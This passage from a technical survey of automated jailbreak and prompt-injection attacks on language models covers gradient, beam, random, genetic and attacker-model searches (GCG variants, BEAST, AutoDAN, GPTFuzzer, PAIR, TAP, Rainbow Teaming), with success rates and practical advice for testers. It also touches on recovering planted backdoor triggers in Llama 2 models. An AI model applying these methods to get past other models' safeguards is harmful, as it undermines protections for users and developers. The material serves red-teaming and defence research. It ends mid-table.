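Changing one token per step is also slow, and it fails when two swaps help only in combination. I-GCG changes several tokens at once and adjusts the number as it goes. For difficult requests, it starts from suffixes that worked on easier ones. It also uses more varied target wording than "Sure".

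### Cheaper steps

Nearly all the computation goes into exact scoring. A backward pass that computes only the gradient of the input costs about as much as a forward pass, so one step costs roughly 514 passes, and 512 of them score candidates. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, use a small "draft" model to screen the candidates first:

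1. The draft model scores all 512 candidates, and the target model scores a small random sample of them.
2. The method compares how the two models rank the sample. The agreement α runs from 0, for opposite rankings, to 1, for identical ones.
3. The target model then scores only the (1 − α) × 512/R candidates that did best on the draft model, where R is a setting.

With R = 8, for example, unrelated rankings (α = 0.5) leave 32 candidates and strong agreement (α = 0.9) leaves about 6. With GPT-2 as the draft model, the method cut the time per step on Llama 2 from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds. Success rates also rose, and Zhao and colleagues think this is because the added randomness keeps the search from getting stuck. In a separate comparison of draft models, a small model related to Llama raised the success rate from 69% to 91%, while Flan-T5 lowered it to 57%.

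Prompt injection makes each pass take more computation, because the injected text may sit in the middle of a long document. The software can reuse its computations for the tokens before the injected text, but changing that text alters the computations for every token after it. Wang and colleagues recompute only some of the later tokens, mainly those that most influence the target output. They also calculate the gradient from a random part of the document, which saves memory. On one set of long documents, these two changes reduced the time from 2,737 to 1,040 seconds and the memory from 165 to 54 gigabytes, while the success rate rose by 10%.

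Experiments by Wang and colleagues also show that a search tolerates errors in the gradient better than errors in the scoring. A rough gradient still produces useful shortlists because exact scoring removes the bad candidates. No later step corrects scoring errors, so they can send the whole search in the wrong direction. When the researchers simply cut the document short before scoring, the results got worse.

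Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, replace the backward pass with a linear prediction from the model's activations. For one-step attacks that change embeddings directly, this produced successes about six times as fast, though a smaller share of attempts succeeded. It can't speed up greedy coordinate gradient nearly as much, because the backward pass is only about 1/514 of that method's computation.

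### Searching over blends of tokens

Another approach optimizes continuous weights during the search instead of swapping tokens. Each position has a weight for every token in the vocabulary, and the model's input at that position is the weighted average of the token embeddings. The loss changes smoothly with the weights, so ordinary gradient descent works. At the end, the search keeps the token with the largest weight at each position.

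This last step, rounding to a single token, can undo all the progress the search has made. In the toy example, a blend of 5/12 "lamp", 4/12 "river" and 3/12 "violet" has the embedding (1, 0.5), where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.2 and the probability of "Purple" is 82%. But "lamp" has the largest weight, so rounding returns the token the search started with, and the probability falls back to 23%.

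PEZ and GBDA both try to address the gap between blends of tokens and real tokens. PEZ rounds its continuous values to the nearest real tokens before every loss calculation, then uses the resulting gradient to update the continuous values. GBDA adds random noise to the weights of each blend and sharpens them, so that most blends are close to a single token. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such methods have had limited success partly because the gap matters more in very large models.

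Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, narrow the blends gradually. Their method, ADC, keeps only the S largest weights at each position, with

S = exp(number of target tokens the model still gets wrong).

With ten wrong tokens, S is about 22,000, which barely restricts the search. S falls to 20 with three wrong tokens and to 1 with none, at which point every position holds a single real token. The search can therefore explore freely while it is far from the target, and it needs almost no rounding when it finishes.

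Fixed limits worked much less reliably. Keeping three tokens per position gave a 98.5% success rate on Vicuna but 0% on Llama 2, where the gradual version reached 96.2%. Momentum was just as important, and without it the success rate on Llama 2 fell to 4%. ADC is weaker at the end of a search, when the loss is low. Its success rate at eliciting exact strings from Llama 2 was 32.6%, compared with 41.3% for greedy coordinate gradient. Running ADC first and then 100 steps of greedy coordinate gradient raised the rate to 75.4% and used two thirds of the computation of greedy coordinate gradient alone.

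Cakar and colleagues developed Soft-GCG, which uses the same kind of noise as GBDA but steadily sharpens the blends during the run. It took 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 minutes for greedy coordinate gradient, and had a higher success rate on Llama 2. They measured success by phrase matching and produced only one suffix per configuration in the long runs, so the speedup is better established than the higher success rate.

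### How much the changes help

These are the reported success rates on harmful requests to Llama 2 7B:

| Change | Source | Greedy coordinate gradient | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum (MAC) | Xu and colleagues | 54% | 56% |
| Several swaps, varied targets, better starting point (I-GCG) | Xu and colleagues | 54% | 100% |
| Direction before distance, new score (TAO-Attack) | Xu and colleagues | 54% | 100% |
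| Screening with a draft model | Zhao and colleagues | 69% | 81% |
| Gradually narrowed blends (ADC) | Hu and colleagues | 54% | 96% |

Only comparisons within a row mean much, because the baseline varies. For greedy coordinate gradient on this model, Hu and colleagues also cite 34.5% on HarmBench requests, about half the 69% that Zhao and colleagues measured by phrase matching on a different set of requests.

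The two results of 100% are weak evidence about search algorithms alone, because I-GCG and TAO-Attack changed both the score and the search, and the previous section showed how much a better score can help. Since both methods reached 100%, the test also can't show which is better. ADC is clearer evidence of a better search, because it used the same kind of target and the same judge as its baseline. Momentum's two-point difference could easily be chance. When Tan and colleagues repeated their attacks ten times with different random seeds on two small models, the standard deviation was between 2 and 5 points.

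### Placement other than at the end

Most tests put the free tokens at the end of the prompt, but the algorithm doesn't require this. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) tested it on 100 harmful requests with the free tokens either before or after the request. Placing them first worked better on Qwen2.5 7B (60% against 45%) and worse on Mistral 7B (71% against 94%). On the other three models, placing them last worked better by 1 to 8 percentage points.

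Eddoubi and colleagues also moved the optimised tokens to the other end of the prompt and counted an attack as successful if either placement worked. This raised the success rate for Vicuna from 83% to 99% when the search had optimised the tokens for the start. Some of the gain may come from the extra attempt, because they don't report a control that tries the same placement twice. Still, a tester who searched only for suffixes could have missed a quarter of the successful attacks on Qwen2.5. For prompt injections, the document and the application usually determine the placement, so the search should use the position that a real attacker could control.

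### Results on newer models

Much of the evidence for these improvements comes from Llama 2 and Vicuna, which date from 2023. On newer models, success rates are often lower, but the searches have also been smaller. Tan and colleagues measured a 4% success rate on GPT-OSS-20B, and 12% on harmful coding requests. Their search tried 100 candidates per step for 200 steps, which is 8% of the original number of candidates. They conclude that larger models are harder to attack, but their three models came from different developers, so differences in training could explain the trend equally well.

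Within the Gemma 3 family, Cakar and colleagues found that Soft-GCG succeeded on 58% of requests with the 1B model, 34% with the 4B model and 0% with the 12B model. This is better evidence for an effect of size, though it again comes from a small search. Gemma 3 also has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, about eight times as large as Llama 2's, which gives Soft-GCG many more weights to adjust at each position. A search that works on Llama 2 may therefore need more steps on Gemma 3.

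A model can resist one search completely and still be vulnerable to a better one. Hu and colleagues tested a version of the Zephyr model trained to resist this kind of attack. Greedy coordinate gradient had a success rate of 0% on it, while ADC followed by greedy coordinate gradient reached 26.5%. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that Meta-SecAlign, a pair of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that Meta trained to resist prompt injection, remained vulnerable to optimised injections.

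### Recognising a failed search

A search can get stuck at a local optimum, a suffix that no available swap improves. If the search accepts only improvements, the loss then stays flat. The gradient and the shortlist also stay the same, so each step draws another 512 candidates from the same 5,120 swaps. After 30 flat steps the search has tried about 95% of them, and after 50 steps about 99%. More steps are then pointless, and the tester needs a longer shortlist, swaps of several tokens or a new starting point. Under the original rule, which always takes the best candidate in the batch, the loss of a stuck search moves up and down around the same value instead.

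Restarts are the simplest remedy, and ADC runs 16 of them in parallel. Wang and colleagues calculate the gradient from a different part of the document after a run of candidates without improvement, for example 100. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse candidate to try to reach a better region later, but the evidence that this helps is weak. Zhao and colleagues found almost no change in success rate, at 68% against 69%. Tan and colleagues found a small gain when they judged success by phrase matching but no clear difference when GPT-4o was the judge, and doubling one temperature setting made both results worse.

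If the loss levels off close to zero, the search has reached its target. The tester should then change the target or the score if the judge still rejects the replies.

Some suffixes fail because their tokens change when someone sends the suffix as text. The search works with token IDs, but a user types characters, which the tokenizer splits again. If the search places "ket" and "tle" next to each other, the tokenizer may merge them into the single token "kettle". The model then receives a different input from the one the search scored, so a suffix with a low loss in the log fails when the tester pastes it into the chat interface.

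Greedy coordinate gradient converts each candidate to text and back to tokens, and drops those that change. But as Geisler and colleagues note, it skips this filter when every candidate in a batch would fail. The search can then continue with a suffix that no user could send. Logging how many candidates pass the filter or recomputing the final loss from the text reveals this.

A mistake in the chat template causes similar symptoms. If the system prompt is missing or the template adds an extra space, the search may reach a low loss on a prompt that the deployed application never produces. Before starting, the tester can send one ordinary request through both the search code and the real application and check that the two token sequences match exactly.

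## Beam, random and genetic search without gradients

Some interfaces return token probabilities but not the weights, so a tester can score candidates but can't compute a gradient. Even with the weights, computing the gradient may take more memory than the hardware has. Gradient-free methods also suit inputs that must read as ordinary text, because a gradient ranks tokens only by their estimated effect on the loss. Dropping the gradient saves little time, because scoring candidates takes nearly all the computation.

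Beam, random and genetic search all propose, score and select candidates, and differ only in where the candidates come from. Beam search takes them from a language model's predictions, random search generates them at random, and genetic search derives them from the best candidates so far.

### BEAST, a beam search

Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, introduced BEAST. It writes a suffix from left to right and keeps several partial suffixes, called beams, at once:

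1. Give the target model the user's request and sample k₁ different next tokens from its predictions. Each token starts one beam.
2. For each beam, sample k₂ different next tokens from the model's predictions. This gives k₁ × k₂ candidates.
3. Close the user's turn after each candidate and compute the loss of the target output.
4. Keep the k₁ candidates with the lowest loss as the new beams, and save the best candidate of any length.
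5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the suffixes reach the chosen length, then return the best one saved.

With the usual settings for a 7B model (15 beams, 15 samples each and 40 tokens), a full run of BEAST scores 8,775 candidates, about 3% of the number scored in a standard run of greedy coordinate gradient. However, BEAST never revises a token, so a poor early choice stays in every suffix that grows from it.

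Here is one round with two beams, "Answer" and "Also", and three samples per beam. The user has asked about the weather, and the target is again "Purple kettles sing".

| Candidate | Probability of the new token | Loss of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in | 30% | 9.6 |
| Answer with | 12% | 9.1 |
| Answer like | 4% | 8.7 |
| Also tell | 15% | 10.8 |
| Also mention | 8% | 9.4 |
| Also say | 5% | 9.3 |

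The search keeps "Answer like" and "Answer with". Both extend "Answer", so every later suffix will start with that word, although "Also say" was only slightly worse and might have led to a better suffix.

Sampling from the model keeps the text readable by excluding unlikely tokens, including some that would lower the loss a lot. For example, "Answer kettles" might have had a loss of 6, but if the model gives "kettles" a one-in-a-million chance of following "Answer", the search will almost never propose it. The number of samples, k₂, controls this trade-off. BEAST samples without replacement, so a larger k₂ forces it to try less likely tokens. If k₂ equalled the vocabulary size, BEAST would score every token regardless of readability.

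Sadasivan and colleagues tested BEAST on 100 harmful requests, using one Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card with 48 GB of memory. On Vicuna 7B, it succeeded on 66% of requests in ten seconds with three beams and three samples, and on 98% in 2.65 minutes with fifteen of each. With a limit of one minute per request, it succeeded on 89% for Vicuna 7B but only 9% for Llama 2 7B, and a second minute raised the Llama 2 figure to 12%. A perplexity filter cut the one-minute result on Vicuna to 70%, so the suffixes were only partly readable.

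These figures come from phrase matching, which counted an attack as successful if any of five replies lacked a refusal phrase. Human raters considered 96% of 50 Vicuna responses real successes. But *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) reports a 12% success rate for BEAST on Vicuna, using the HarmBench requests and a trained classifier as the judge. The human ratings suggest that the judge alone doesn't explain this gap, so the requests or the search settings probably matter too.

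### Proposals from a diffusion model

BEAST works from left to right because most language models predict only the next token. A diffusion language model can fill in blanks anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, combine such a model with the token swaps of greedy coordinate gradient. Their search starts from 80 blanks, and each step works like this:

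1. Choose 20 positions at random, and at each one take the diffusion model's 32 most likely tokens.
2. Pick 64 of these 640 replacements as candidates.
3. Let the diffusion model fill in any remaining blanks in one pass, because the target model can't read a text with blanks.
4. Score the completed texts on the target model. Keep the new token from the best one and discard the temporary filling.

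Without the temporary filling, the share of runs that produced the exact target opening on Llama 3 8B fell from 100% to 42%. It fell to zero when the search chose among the proposals at random instead of by loss.

The score also includes a penalty for high perplexity. Removing it raised average perplexity from 78 to 949 and cut the success rate behind a perplexity filter from 85% to 17%. Proposing likely tokens is not enough to keep the text fluent, because a search that always picks the proposal with the lowest loss can still build an unnatural prompt from individually plausible swaps.

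The method succeeded on 85% of 48 requests on Llama 3 8B, compared with 23% for the best of the other methods. A run took 16 minutes on average on an Nvidia A100. On the 70B model, the method succeeded on 71% of requests and took 37 minutes. But Turbal and colleagues compressed the target models to 4 bits per weight and limited every method to an hour. Greedy coordinate gradient scored 0% on the compressed Llama 3 8B and 25% on the uncompressed one, so the test conditions account for some of the difference. The new method also used language models to choose its final prompt from a pool of successful candidates, which can raise success rates a lot.

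### Random search and a good starting point

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, use an even simpler search. It starts with a 25-token suffix and changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random position. The search keeps the change if it makes the model more likely to begin its reply with "Sure", and otherwise returns to the previous suffix. A run tries up to 10,000 changes.

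A single token is normally a poor target, but here a hand-written template surrounds the request and shapes the rest of the reply. In the kettle example, the template's fixed instructions would make "kettles sing" likely to follow "Purple", so the suffix would only have to raise the probability of "Purple".

This score works on some commercial interfaces. OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens, but Andriushchenko and colleagues could usually get "Sure" into the top 20 by changing the prompt. Noise was a bigger problem. Identical queries to GPT-4 Turbo gave different probabilities, so a search that accepts every apparent improvement will sometimes accept a change that scored higher only by chance. Scoring promising changes again would reduce these errors but use more queries.

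For difficult requests, the search can start from a suffix that worked on an easier one, as I-GCG does. Andriushchenko and colleagues call this self-transfer. They measured each part's contribution on 50 requests, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Target model | Template alone | With random search | Also starting from an earlier suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
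| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | not reported | 96% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | not needed | not needed |

Starting from an earlier suffix doubled the success rate on Llama 2 but made no difference on Llama 3, where random search had already reached 100%. It also means the successes are not independent, since many may derive from one good suffix. A fair count of the search effort includes the search that found that suffix.

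A good search can't always make up for an unsuitable template. On R2D2, a model trained to resist greedy coordinate gradient, the standard template with random search and an earlier suffix reached a 12% attack success rate. A different template reached 90% without any search, and random search raised this to 100%.

Random search also benefits from a smaller search space. In a 2024 competition, participants had to find secret triggers of 5 to 15 tokens that the organisers had planted in five versions of Llama 2 7B. Andriushchenko and colleagues guessed that training on the triggers had changed their tokens' embeddings unusually strongly. By comparing the five models, they cut the vocabulary to between 33 and 62 tokens for four of them and 480 for the fifth. With 62 tokens, there are fewer than a billion five-token sequences, compared with about 3 × 10²² for the full vocabulary. They won the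 competition by running random search on these short lists, with some use of gradients in the submitted version.

### Random search without a template

Nurlanov and colleagues tested whether random search still works without a template or gradients. Their method, RAILS, starts from an arbitrary string. In each step it scores 1,024 random changes and continues from the best one. In a comparison on Llama 2 7B, every method got a 20-token suffix and 250,000 candidates:

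| Method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Greedy coordinate gradient | 45% ± 5 |
| Random changes, using the suffix with the lowest loss | 42% ± 4 |
| RAILS with one final attempt | 78% ± 3 |
| RAILS with several final attempts | 80% ± 2 |
| RAILS without its stricter loss | 77% ± 1 |

The results in the first two rows are too close to tell apart, so the gradient gave no clear advantage at this budget. This fits Geisler and colleagues' finding that random changes with a better score can beat greedy coordinate gradient.

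Under greedy decoding, a low loss doesn't guarantee the target output. RAILS therefore uses a stricter loss, which adds a large penalty for every target token that comes after the model's first departure from the target. The correction is sensible, but it raised success by only about three points.

Most of the improvement came from the way RAILS chooses its final suffixes. It saves every candidate from the search and picks 100 of them: the 50 with the lowest loss, and the best one from each of 50 random steps. The target model answers each of these in full, and a judge selects the ones that work. The suffixes with the lowest loss are often nearly identical and fail together, so adding candidates from random steps raised success in this selection stage from about 78% to 86%.

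Greedy coordinate gradient had no such selection step in this comparison, so the gap between 45% and 80% shows the value of checking many candidates with a judge. A tester could add the same step to a gradient-guided search. One clear advantage of random search is that it can add up losses from models with different tokenizers, because each model only needs the candidate as text.

### Genetic search over sentences and words

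*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies genetic search to whole prompts that read as ordinary text. The pool of candidates, called the population, starts as a language model's rewordings of one human-written jailbreak prompt. A prompt's fitness is the negative of its token-forcing loss, so higher is better.

The best prompts, called the elite, pass to the next generation unchanged. The algorithm selects parents for the rest at random, with probabilities proportional to e^fitness. Fitness is the logarithm of the target's probability, so e^fitness equals that probability. If three prompts produce "Purple kettles sing" with probabilities of 0.10, 0.03 and 0.01, the algorithm selects them as parents 71%, 21% and 7% of the time.

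Crossover then swaps sentences between two parent prompts. For example, crossing "You are a poet. Keep it short." with "You love kitchens. Use colour words." might produce "You are a poet. Use colour words." In the mutation step, a language model rewords some of the new prompts while keeping their meaning.

AutoDAN also searches at the level of words. Each word gets the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, averaged with its score from the previous round. High-scoring words then replace near-synonyms in other prompts. This score is crude because a word can score highly just by appearing in a good prompt, but the next fitness test will usually expose a bad replacement.

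On Llama 2 7B, AutoDAN succeeded on 61% of requests, as judged by phrase matching, against 45% for greedy coordinate gradient. Its prompts had an average perplexity of 54, against 1,028 for the gradient method. These tests used no system prompt, and Liu and colleagues report that AutoDAN does poorly when Llama 2 has a robust one. Nurlanov and colleagues' comparison lists AutoDAN at 90% on Vicuna but only 2.4% on Llama 2, which suggests that its success on Llama 2 depends heavily on the test conditions.

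### Random tokens or human-written seeds

Genetic search can also start from random tokens. Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, searched for a universal suffix, starting with a population of 10 to 30 random token sequences. They assumed access only to the model's replies, so they couldn't use the token-forcing loss. Instead, they used a separate model to embed each reply and the target phrase, and measured fitness as the similarity between the two embeddings. One run took 100 generations and 50,000 to 150,000 queries. A more recent method, *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026), also includes suffixes of random tokens in its starting population.

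Lapid and colleagues report average success rates of 94–96% on Vicuna 7B and about 98% on Llama 2 7B. These numbers probably overstate the suffixes' effect, because the researchers also told the models to start with the target phrase if they knew the answer, and counted any reply that did so without a stock refusal as a success. Even without a suffix, Llama 2 met this standard for 16% of requests. It also appeared more vulnerable than Vicuna, the reverse of the results for BEAST and AutoDAN. The experiment shows that a genetic search can steer the opening of a reply using text alone, but it is weak evidence about whether the search can elicit harmful answers.

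*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapts fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program many altered inputs to make it crash. The starting inputs, or seeds, are 77 jailbreak templates that people had published online. In each round, the method picks a seed and uses ChatGPT to write a similar one, combine it with another seed, extend it, shorten it or rephrase it. If a judge decides that the new template worked, it joins the pool of seeds.

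Choosing the next seed means balancing templates that have worked well against templates with few tries. A standard formula for this gives each seed the score

average reward + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1)),

where N is the total number of rounds, n is how often the method has picked this seed, and c sets the weight on exploration. With N = 100 and c = 0.5, a seed with an average reward of 0.4 after 50 tries scores 0.61. A seed that failed its only try scores 1.07, so the method tries it again first.

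GPTFuzzer needs only the model's replies, but its feedback is coarse. It discards a template that nearly worked along with one that had no effect, whereas AutoDAN can measure a small rise in the probability of the target response. Good seeds help compensate because they produce successes early enough to guide the search.

### Loss of diversity

In the beam search example, one of two starting words disappeared after a single round. Genetic search also loses candidates, partly by chance. If the algorithm draws ten parents with replacement from ten equally fit candidates, each candidate has a 35% chance of leaving no descendants. Differences in fitness speed up the loss. Under AutoDAN's selection rule, a prompt that makes the target a hundred times as likely as another prompt does becomes a parent a hundred times as often. Soon most of the population descends from it, and crossover only exchanges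 nearly identical sentences.

A simpler version of AutoDAN, which exchanged sentences but didn't score words, seems to have got stuck in this way. Its loss stayed flat while the full version's kept falling. Liu and colleagues describe this as a local optimum. A flat loss doesn't prove that the population has become uniform, so a tester should also examine the candidates, for example by counting how many members of the initial population still have descendants.

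In GPTFuzzer, a seed that succeeds early can produce many successful descendants, and the search then keeps modifying one family of templates. Yu and colleagues limit this by arranging the seeds in a family tree. The search sometimes picks an older ancestor instead of the newest descendant, and it reduces the reward for templates many generations from the original seed. This reduction makes the search slightly less efficient at repeating a known success, but a developer usually learns more from a second weakness than from another variation on the first.

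### Separating the search from its starting prompt

A high success rate may come more from the starting prompt than from the search. Before running GPTFuzzer, Yu and colleagues tried its 77 human-written templates on 100 questions. The best template worked on 99% of questions with both Vicuna 7B and ChatGPT, so a search had little left to improve. On Llama 2 7B, the best template worked on 20% of questions, and 47 templates never worked. Testing whether the search helps therefore requires a model like Llama 2. Yu and colleagues report that GPTFuzzer had a success rate above 90% on ChatGPT and Llama 2 even when it started from templates that had failed, which is better evidence that the search works.

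Liu and colleagues added the parts of AutoDAN one at a time and measured phrase-matching success on Llama 2 7B:

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Human-written jailbreak prompt, no search | 2% |
| Genetic search from a plainer prompt | 27% |
| Genetic search from the jailbreak prompt | 42% |
| With rewording by a language model | 56% |
| With word-level search | 61% |

The jailbreak prompt had almost no effect on its own, but starting the search from it instead of the plainer prompt added 15 points. This difference may understate how much AutoDAN depends on human writing, because a human also wrote the plainer prompt, which was of similar length and told the model to answer every query.

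On Llama 2 7B, the template alone scored 0% and random search with the template reached 50%, but the template may still have been essential to that result. Andriushchenko and colleagues don't include a test of the search without the template in their main results. The closest substitute is the 42% that Nurlanov and colleagues reached with random changes and no template, though they used different requests, a different judge and 250,000 candidates instead of at most 10,000 per run. The template may therefore have mainly reduced the number of candidates needed.

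A tester can separate the effects of the template and the search on a particular model by measuring success rates for the plain request, the template alone, the search alone, and the two together, with the same judge and number of attempts for each. The first two need no search, so they take little compute and can be run first. If the template alone succeeds on nearly every request, as it did on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the tester has found a serious weakness but learned nothing about the search algorithm.

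## Language models as attackers, prompted and trained

AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer use a language model to reword prompts, but a fixed rule decides which prompts to reword. An attacker model can take over more of the search by reading the target model's reply, identifying why the attempt failed and writing the next one. This requires only the target's replies, so it can be used on any model a tester can chat with.

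An attacker model also searches a much smaller space. If it effectively chooses among 20 likely tokens at each position, it can write about 10²⁶ different 20-token prompts, while a token search on Llama 2 has a space of about 10⁹⁰ sequences. Nearly all of the attacker model's prompts make sense. But it will almost never write a gibberish suffix like those greedy coordinate gradient finds, so its failure is not evidence that such suffixes don't exist.

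The target's answer often contains clues about how to improve the attack. Suppose the tester again wants a reply about the weather to start with "Purple kettles sing", and the target gives the forecast but adds that kettles have nothing to do with the weather. The token-forcing loss would reduce this result to a single number. An attacker model can read the objection and address it, for example by asking for the forecast as a nonsense poem that opens with those words.

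### PAIR

PAIR, the method of Chao and colleagues, is the simplest version of this idea. It uses an attacker model, a target model and a judge:

1. The attacker reads its instructions, which contain the goal, and writes a candidate prompt. It also writes a short note on how to improve on its previous attempt.
2. The target answers the candidate. It sees only this prompt and none of the earlier attempts.
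3. The judge decides whether the answer counts as a failure.
4. If it doesn't, the prompt, the answer and the score go into the attacker's conversation history, and the attacker tries again.

One such conversation is called a stream. Chao and colleagues ran 30 streams of at most three attempts each, for a maximum of 90 queries, compared with 256,000 for greedy coordinate gradient. The streams used three versions of the attacker's instructions, based on role play, logical argument and appeals to authority. Role play was the most effective, and it alone found 82 of the 88 jailbreaks on Vicuna 13B.

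PAIR jailbroke Vicuna on 88% of 100 requests, Gemini Pro on 73% and GPT-4 on 48%, but Llama 2 7B on only 4% and Claude 2 on 0%. The low scores are weak evidence of robustness, because greedy coordinate gradient also scored only 2% on Llama 2 in this test, far below its results elsewhere, and the judge, Llama Guard, misses many jailbreaks.

Chao and colleagues also removed parts of the attacker's instructions. The success rate on Vicuna fell from 93% to 76% without examples of successful prompts, and to 87% without the note on how to improve. The drop to 87% could easily be chance, since the rate with the full instructions was 88% in one experiment and 93% in another.

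### Breadth and depth

A tester with 90 queries can run many short streams or a few long ones. The choice matters because attempts in one stream aren't independent. They share a history, and an attacker that starts with a poor idea tends to keep refining it.

For example, suppose that 20% of streams start with an idea that can work, and that each attempt in such a stream succeeds 30% of the time. The other streams never succeed. A stream of three attempts then succeeds with probability

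0.2 × (1 − 0.7³) ≈ 0.13,

and 30 of them find a jailbreak with probability 1 − 0.87³⁰, or about 98%. Three streams of 30 attempts almost always succeed if they start well, but all three start badly in 0.8³ of cases, so the search succeeds only 49% of the time.

Chao and colleagues found that most successes came on the first or second attempt and that further attempts added less and less. Beyond 50 attempts per stream, performance fell because the attacker got stuck in a loop. But they measured this on Vicuna, which is easy to jailbreak. Three attempts may be too few for a model that needs several rounds of adjustment, so a tester should plot successes by attempt number before setting the number of attempts per stream.

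### Tree of Attacks with Pruning

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR so that a search can follow several ideas and drop the bad ones. Their method, TAP, builds a tree of prompts. In each round:

1. The attacker writes four variations of every prompt still in the tree.
2. An evaluator model checks whether each variation still asks for the original thing, and deletes those that don't before the target sees them.
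3. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
4. Otherwise, the ten highest-scoring prompts stay in the tree, each with its own conversation history.

The search stops after ten rounds. It generates at most 4 prompts in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each of the other eight, for a total of at most 340. PAIR is the special case with one variation per prompt and no deletions.

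Mehrotra and colleagues tested the parts of TAP on 50 requests to GPT-4 Turbo:

| Version | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without deleting off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |
| PAIR | 44% | 47.1 |

Checking that a prompt is on topic before sending it saves more than half of the queries. It may also raise the success rate, although the 12-point difference amounts to only six requests. Without the check, off-topic prompts can take up places in the top ten. If the attacker drifts from the original goal to asking for a harmless poem, the target will write one, and an evaluator may score that answer above a refusal. Prompts that still pursue the goal then drop out of the tree.

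Removing branching also removes selection, because the tree never contains more than one prompt and the fourth step has nothing to choose from. The 36-point drop therefore measures the loss of both. It isn't due to a lack of attempts, because Mehrotra and colleagues ran the version without branching 40 times per request and counted the request as a success if any run succeeded.

GPT-4 both guided these searches and judged which attacks succeeded, but Mehrotra and colleagues report that human labels gave similar results. TAP doesn't always beat PAIR, though. In HarmBench results listed in *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025), TAP was ahead on Vicuna 13B (71% against 59%) but slightly behind on Llama 2 7B (5.5% against 7.5%). Choosing the best of several variations helps little when the target refuses them all and every answer gets the lowest score.

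### Searching for variety

PAIR and TAP stop at the first success for each request, but a developer who wants to repair a model needs many different failures. A genetic search may not find them either, because its population easily fills up with variants of one good prompt (see the previous section).

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) addresses this with MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best solution of every type instead of the best overall. It stores prompts in a grid called the archive. One axis lists risks, such as fraud or violence, and the other lists styles of attack, such as slang, role play or emotional manipulation. Each cell holds one prompt. The search repeats these steps:

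1. Pick a stored prompt at random, and pick a cell for the new prompt.
2. Have a language model rewrite the stored prompt to fit the risk and style of that cell.
3. Run the new prompt through the target model.
4. Have a judge compare the result with that of the prompt already in the cell, and keep the better one.

With ten risks and ten styles, the archive has 100 cells. A very strong prompt can replace only the prompt in its own cell, so it can't take over the whole population, but rewritten versions of it can still be useful in other cells. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that covers the method, notes that a prompt that works for one risk often needs only small changes to work for another.

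The finished archive also shows which kinds of attack work on the target model. An empty or low-scoring cell is ambiguous, because the target may resist that kind of attack or the rewriting model may be bad at producing it. The variety of the prompts also depends on the labels. Two prompts in different cells may exploit the same weakness in different words, and nothing directs the search toward styles that the labels leave out.

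Keeping only one prompt per cell also discards successful attacks that a developer could use for training. In each cell, *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps every prompt that scores above a threshold, unless its wording overlaps too much with existing prompts.

### Remembering what worked

Each PAIR stream starts from scratch, even if the attacker has already solved a similar request. AutoDAN-Turbo, a successor to AutoDAN, stores the tactics behind successful attacks and gives them to the attacker for later attacks. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* that AutoDAN-Turbo found only a few dozen new tactics over many trials.

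The stored tactics can also come from people. WildTeaming, an earlier method, collected over 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 jailbreak tactics from the internet, and inserts random combinations into the attacker's instructions. One request with two tactics gives more than 8 trillion combinations. Zymet and colleagues replaced the random choice with a small neural network that learns which combinations work on a particular target. In each trial it looks at 500 random combinations and predicts a success score for each, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. It then draws a random number from each prediction,

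r ~ Normal(μ, σ²),

and the attacker uses the combination with the highest draw. This is called Thompson sampling, and it gives uncertain options a chance. If one combination has a predicted score of 0.5 ± 0.05 and another has 0.3 ± 0.2, the second wins about one time in six. The network learns from the judge's verdict after each trial, and a combination that succeeds can't be chosen again.

In 10,000 trials against Llama 3 70B, random combinations succeeded 8.8% of the time. Combinations chosen by the network succeeded 15.5% of the time with a setting that favours exploration and 45.0% with one that favours combinations similar to past successes. The network also chooses the harmful request, so part of the gain may come from picking requests that Llama answers more readily, which wouldn't help a tester who has to cover a fixed list.

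### The target model as critic and as proposer

In all of these methods, one model works out why an attack failed and then writes the next attack. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) separated these two jobs in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*. They tested agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) in simulated telecom, workflow, customer-management and coding applications. A program judged each attack by checking the final state of the simulation, for example whether a forbidden refund had gone through, so a reply that only sounded harmful didn't count.

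After an attack failed, either the target's session or a separate session explained why. Then either the target's session or a separate attacker wrote the next attempt. Every role within a comparison used the same model, so the differences come from each session's context.

| Explains the failure | Writes the next attack | All attacks | Direct requests | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
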